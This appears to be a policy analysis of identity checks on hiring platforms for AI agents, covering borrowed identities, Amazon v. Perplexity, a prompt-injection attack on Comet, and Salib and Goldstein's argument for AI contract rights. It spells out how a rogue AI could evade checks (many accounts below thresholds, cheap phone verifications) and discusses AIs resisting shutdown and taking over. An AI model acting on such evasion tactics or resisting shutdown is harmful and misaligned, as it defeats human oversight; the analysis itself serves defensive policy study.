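No one knows how often a borrowed identity fails when a requester uses it, because nearly all the evidence concerns fake workers. An AI's requester account might last longer than a fake worker's because it pays people instead of cheating them, but it might attract attention sooner if the person named on it can't explain the errands.

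### Remedies and their results

Limits on how many accounts one identity can open force an AI to borrow more identities. The Cambridge research shows why these limits have little effect when each platform sets its own. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so even if each platform allows only one account per number, the buyer can still open hundreds. A limit would be more effective if platforms shared it, or if SIM cards were harder to get. Japanese verifications cost 49 times as much as British ones, and the researchers think high prices probably reduce abuse, but they can't confirm this from their price data.

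Bans on the trade have had local effects. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers but kept selling verifications with numbers from other countries. The UK outlawed SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge team planned to use its index to measure the results once the law took effect.

Linking accounts has a better record. It exposed the shared identity card in Huntress's case, and may be how Outlier found the 40 accounts it blocked. The FBI notes that North Korean workers go through bank accounts, addresses and profiles unusually fast because companies keep banning them, and that this turnover is a clue. An AI that replaced each blocked account with a new one could give itself away the same way. Linking works only if one organisation sees enough of the accounts. The FBI also warns that aggressive screening can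 catch honest applicants.

Penalties for lending are now substantial. In the roughly five months to May 2026, US courts sentenced eight people for hosting laptops. Yet in October the FBI reported that North Korean workers were relying on helpers more than before. The sentences may still have deterred some people, but recruiters who look for people in financial trouble are choosing those with the most reason to take the risk. Fortune reports that laptop farms have also begun to appear outside the United States. According to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*, researchers expect the disruption from the Texas raids to be short-lived.

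Warnings may reach such people before they commit a crime. Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts telling would-be booter customers that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for about six months while those elsewhere kept rising, but the effect faded soon after the adverts ended. Similar adverts could appear to people searching for work doing interviews in someone else's place, though nobody has published a test of this.

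British police also set up fake booter sites, which collected the details of people who registered and then warned them. Together with the seizures, this made users less confident that the market was safe, and some operators left. Police could likewise pose as people willing to lend an identity, and an AI would have trouble telling them from real lenders. If decoys doubled the 5% risk of exposure assumed earlier for each identity, the chance that at least one of ten identities is exposed would rise from about 40% to about 65%.

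## What the checks cost lawful agents and the people they serve

Almost everyone who faces an identity check on a hiring platform is trying to do something lawful. Some use personal agents, such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots, which shop and make bookings for them. Others run small firms that buy an hour of work at a time, and still others are workers who lose work when a check blocks the customer.

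### Time, money and wrong rejections

The burden of an identity check depends mostly on how often platforms repeat it. Suppose a courier platform asks David for his passport and a selfie before it accepts an order from his agent. The agent can fill in the form, but David has to stop what he is doing to take the selfie. If this takes ten minutes and he values his time at $30 an hour, the check costs him $5, a fifth of the price of a $25 errand. If one check covers 50 errands, the cost falls to ten cents per errand.

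Some people give up on applications because of identity checks. In a 2022 survey by Signicat, a company that sells identity checks, 68% of European consumers said they had abandoned an application for a financial product in the past year. Identity checks probably caused only part of this, since people abandon applications for other reasons too and Signicat profits if clumsy checks appear to drive customers away.

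A check can also reject the right person. A 2024 study for the US General Services Administration tested five commercial systems that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document, using 3,991 volunteers. One of the better systems wrongly rejected about 10.5% of volunteers, plus or minus 4.5 points. Another rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others.

The expense is usually modest for a small firm. When the US Treasury planned its register of beneficial owners, it estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. But it expected more than 30 million companies to file, so the total would have been at least $2.5 billion.

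Platforms have a reason to refuse customers they are unsure about instead of investigating them. A platform that keeps 10% of a $25 errand earns $2.50. If an employee paid $40 an hour takes 15 minutes to review a flagged job, the review costs $10, as much as the platform earns from four errands. Refusing the job costs the platform only $2.50, while the worker loses the other $22.50.

Being identifiable also burdens the user. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet and declines to read the technical details. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because some of the AIs involved had connected through a defence contractor's network. A record that leads to a person helps investigators, but that person may know very little about what happened.

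### A million commissions

Suppose, for illustration, that requesters post a million commissions in a year and 100 of them are illicit. A check that catches 90% of the illicit commissions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 90 illicit commissions and about 10,000 lawful ones. Only about one in 112 flagged commissions would be illicit.

If the platform blocks every flagged job, lawful work worth about $250,000 is lost, or roughly $2,800 for each illicit task stopped. If it reviews them at $10 each, it spends about $100,000, or $1,100 per illicit task. That would be far too much to spend on stopping somebody from buying fake followers but very cheap if the 90 tasks were part of a takeover, and the platform can't tell in advance which it is stopping.

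A more accurate check helps a lot, and so does a second check on flagged requesters. The last row of the table assumes the second check is an identity check that stops 90% of the illicit requesters who reach it and wrongly rejects 10.5% of the lawful ones.

| Check | Illicit tasks stopped | Lawful tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 |
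| Wrongly flags 1%, then asks for identification | 81 | About 1,050 |

Lawful agents would set off a disproportionate share of the false alarms, because an agent's normal habits can look like fraud, as Gorelov noted of banks. Suppose lawful agents place 100,000 of the million commissions and account for half of the false alarms. The checks would then wrongly flag about 5% of their orders, compared with less than 0.6% of the orders people place themselves.

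Frequent customers suffer most because each booking adds another chance of a false alarm. If a property manager's agent books 200 cleaners and couriers a year, and each booking has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 87%, the same as the chance of detection calculated earlier for a takeover plan with 200 commissions. If one alarm is enough to close an account, the platform will remove many of its best customers along with the AI.

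### Amazon, Perplexity and unlabelled agents

The best-known legal dispute over whether an agent must identify itself is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can find and buy goods on Amazon. Amazon wants Perplexity to label the assistant as an AI agent, but Comet presents itself to the site as Google's Chrome browser.

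*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of how its dispute with Perplexity began. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing orders for its customers through a small number of Amazon accounts it managed. It agreed to stop, but the following August Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet assistant in its store and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the assistant. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

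In the letter, Kaba argues that Amazon needs to know when an agent is acting so that it can monitor the agent and restrict harmful conduct. Kaba also complains that Comet may miss the best price, that it doesn't let customers add an item to an existing delivery, and that Amazon has had to spend money tracing and blocking it.

The security concern has some substance. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post that largely supports users who want such agents, describes a demonstration attack on Comet. A user asked the browser to summarise a Reddit page that contained hidden instructions, and the attacker obtained email from the user's Gmail account. Nobody has a complete defence against such attacks.

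Perplexity answered that Amazon was attacking "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. Perplexity argues that a user's agent has the same permissions as the user because it acts only at the user's request. If that is right, a shop that admits a customer must also admit the customer's agent.

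Amazon sued, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against hacking, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out that order. The ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Comet runs on the user's own machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon directly. The judges therefore decided that the user was accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.

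McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges also worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability for using agents. They limited the decision to the hacking laws and the facts before them. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how that affects Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might be able to pursue instead.

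The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. The appeals court had warned in its opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." On 10 September the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

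Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September and told users that an unauthorised agent had broken the site's conditions. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords without seeing them. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

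Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a company that builds a business on other people's shops. But Amazon also earns money from sponsored products, and Educated Guesswork points out that an agent can ignore them. The post argues that the same legal logic would let a website ban browsers that block adverts. It adds that Comet isn't the only browser that identifies itself as Chrome. Vivaldi and Brave often do so because websites sometimes withhold features from browsers they don't recognise.

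A label identifying Comet as software would add little to accountability, because an investigator could already find the principal through the customer's Amazon account and payment card. Amazon would know from the label that software was acting, which could help it spot a hijacked agent but would also make the agent easier to exclude.

If platforms block labelled agents, lawful developers have a reason to make their agents look human. A rogue AI then becomes harder to detect, because many harmless agents also pose as human. A hiring platform that wants developers to label their agents honestly would have to give labelled agents practical access.

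Educated Guesswork also gives a reason not to trust the account holder's name too much. The company behind an agentic browser could send it commands unrelated to what the user asked for, and the resulting requests would still come from the user's computer, with the user's login. Nobody has accused Perplexity of this, but an AI that controlled such a browser could commission work in the name of a customer who had passed every check.

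### Anonymity, leaked documents and exclusion

Some requesters have good reasons to hide their names. Someone leaving a violent partner may want a stranger to collect their belongings without a company recording their new address. A patient may not want a courier platform to know which clinic they use. Hiring records can be especially revealing because they show where people live and when they are away from home.

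In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) consider strict identity verification too intrusive for many online services. They warn that institutions overwhelmed by AI-driven deception might build systems that link a person's legal name to a complete record of their online activity. Personhood credentials would avoid this, but they give up accountability, as the courier example showed.

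Companies sometimes fail to protect the identity documents they collect. In 2025, criminals bribed customer support workers at the crypto exchange Coinbase and took data on nearly 70,000 customers, including images of identity documents. That October, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a support contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age.

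If a hiring platform leaks copies of its customers' passports, they can replace the passports but can't easily change their faces or dates of birth. Thieves also sell leaked documents to people who want to pose as someone else. If every hiring platform kept copies, an AI looking for ten identities would have many more places to steal them from. A platform can reduce this risk by deleting the images and recording only that someone passed the check, but an investigator would then have less to examine.

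Other people have no documents to show. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people lack official identification. Few of them are trying to hire a courier through an AI agent, but the figure leaves out people whose papers the software may reject, such as refugees or people who have changed their names. Anti-bot tests can also hurt the people who gain most from an agent, such as blind customers who can't use a shop's website.

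Banks may close accounts that cost more to check than they earn, a practice known as de-risking. If an account earns a bank $50 a year but triggers two $30 reviews in that time, the bank loses $10 even if both reviews find nothing wrong. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in such decisions, and singled out charities and small money-transfer firms among those affected. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American charities that worked abroad reported trouble with banking.

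Lawful AI agents could face similar treatment, since they place many cheap orders and trigger more alerts than people do. Large companies could negotiate access for their agents. David would have a harder time if he ran an openly available model on his own computer, because no well-known developer would vouch for it.

Credentials also give power to whoever issues them. An issuer that can revoke David's credential can stop him from hiring, shopping and perhaps working on every platform that requires it. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers so that people can choose one they trust. This protects people against one bad issuer but also gives an AI more pseudonyms.

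### The safety case for letting AIs make contracts

Barriers to AIs hiring people might also make conflict between humans and AIs more likely. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that advanced AIs should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue over harm done to them, as corporations already do. The proposal covers AIs that can carry out long-term plans and outperform people at most economically valuable work, whether or not they are conscious.

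Salib and Goldstein's argument begins with present law, under which AI companies own their AIs and can switch them off. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is shut down or reprogrammed. The more it resists, the more reason humans have to disable it. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

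Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, since it already expects to be switched off. Promising not to switch it off doesn't work well either, because humans might break the promise as AIs become more capable, and any security the AI gained would leave humans worse off.

Humans and AIs can both gain from trade. For example, an AI might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, but they could not enforce a general peace treaty between humans and AIs, because a breach might leave nobody able to sue. If both sides expect to make many small bargains, each would lose future gains by attacking.

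Suppose, using invented numbers, that trade is worth 1 to the AI each year and has a 90% chance of continuing to the next. The AI can then expect a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10, but only if both sides stay peaceful.

| AI's choice | Humans' choice | AI's payoff without trade | AI's payoff with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Peace | 6 | 16 |
| Attack | Peace | 10 | 10 |
| Peace | Attack | 0 | 0 |
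| Attack | Attack | 2 | 2 |

Without trade, the AI always does better by attacking, with a payoff of 10 instead of 6 if humans are peaceful and 2 instead of 0 if they attack. With trade, the AI does better by staying peaceful if humans do too, but attacking is still better if it expects them to attack. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are not a panacea.

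The result also depends on humans having something to sell. If the yearly gain from trade fell from 1 to 0.3, peace would be worth only 9 and attacking would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some tasks for longer than many assume. Even if AIs became better at everything, standard economics implies that they could still gain by specialising and leaving some work to people. But that work might be worth less to an AI than the land and energy people use.

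The strongest reply is that lawful contracting gives AIs the means to take over. In Karnofsky's Cold Takes scenario, AIs need money, property and human allies, and contract rights would help them get all three. Those rights would also make an AI's promises to its allies more believable, because the allies could enforce them in court.

Suppose, in the example, each year of trade makes the AI stronger and raises its payoff from attacking peaceful humans by 1. Peace remains worth 16 to the AI, but by the seventh year attacking is worth 17. Trade would then have kept the peace for several years while giving the AI the strength that made war worthwhile. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack sooner, and the AI would know they had that reason.

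Nobody has tested either view, since no AI has such rights. Salib and Goldstein point out that countries may be less likely to go to war if their economies depend on each other. Some historical evidence supports this, but Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

None of this is an argument for anonymous hiring. People can't hold an AI to a contract if they can't identify it, and an AI that keeps changing its name can't build a reputation it would want to keep. Arbel and colleagues, including Salib and Goldstein, argue that the law can reward or punish AIs only if people can tell them apart. They propose the A-corp as a way to do this.

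Safety is a reason to oppose a rule that only humans may hire people, and to oppose checks so slow or expensive that a lawful agent can't realistically pass them. An AI with no way to hire openly gives up no lawful option by hiding, whereas one that can hire openly for an extra dollar has little reason to risk a false identity.

Salib and Goldstein and their critics can mostly agree about today's agents, because an agent with a known user can already trade in that user's name. They disagree about an AI with no accountable principal. Salib and Goldstein's reasoning suggests giving it a lawful way to register and earn money, while their critics would want it cut off from money and labour as soon as anyone found it. The critics have the better case while people can still easily shut such an AI down. If they no longer could, an offer of trade might be one of the few things they had left to bargain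 with.

### Cheaper checks and what they give up

Scaling checks to the risk or volume of the work can reduce the burden on lawful users. A platform might accept a few deliveries a month from anyone with a payment card, require identification above that number, and ask a person to approve jobs that involve a vehicle or access to a building. The rules for crypto transfers already use a similar threshold.

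Suppose such a rule exempts the smallest 80% of the million commissions. The check then wrongly flags about 2,000 lawful tasks instead of about 10,000. But if half of the illicit tasks are also small enough to be exempt, it stops only 45 of them instead of 90.

A patient AI would try to stay below the threshold. If each account can commission five errands without identification, a plan with 200 errands needs 40 accounts. At the average American price of $0.26 for a phone verification, verifying them all would cost about $10. Volume limits therefore offer little protection unless each account also needs something scarcer, such as a separate payment card in a verified name. Limits based on the type of task work better, because an AI that needs a van can't replace the van with several smaller errands.

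A second approach is to verify the principal once and let other platforms rely on the result. David would show his passport to one issuer, which would confirm to each platform that it had checked him. Fewer companies would hold copies of his passport, and he would face one chance of a wrong rejection instead of many. If ten platforms each checked him separately and wrongly rejected 10.5% of honest customers, he would have a 67% chance of at least one rejection, assuming their mistakes were independent. EU countries have to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which could make this approach easier.

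Sharing one check across platforms removes the chance that a later check will catch what the first one missed. Suppose each check spots a forged identity half the time. With ten independent checks, a forger would on average get into five platforms and leave five failed attempts for someone to notice. With one shared check, the forger has an even chance of getting into all ten with no failed attempts. The issuer can partly make up for this by checking more carefully than any one platform could, and by revoking a false identity everywhere at once.

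The third approach is the sealed register of names described earlier, which only investigators with a court order could open. Even if a platform were careless, the register would protect the person leaving a violent partner. To make abuse harder, two separate organisations could each hold part of the key.

The main loss is speed. If a court order takes two weeks and an AI's plan takes three, investigators who notice the first errand immediately still have only one week to stop the plan after learning the name. Platforms also can't compare names with each other, so somebody who uses ten of them may look like ten occasional customers.

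The organisation that holds the names could count each person's orders across platforms and raise an alert when the total becomes unusual, without telling the platforms who the person is. But to keep that count, it would have to know every platform where David hires somebody and how often, which is close to the complete record of his activity that sealed names were supposed to prevent.
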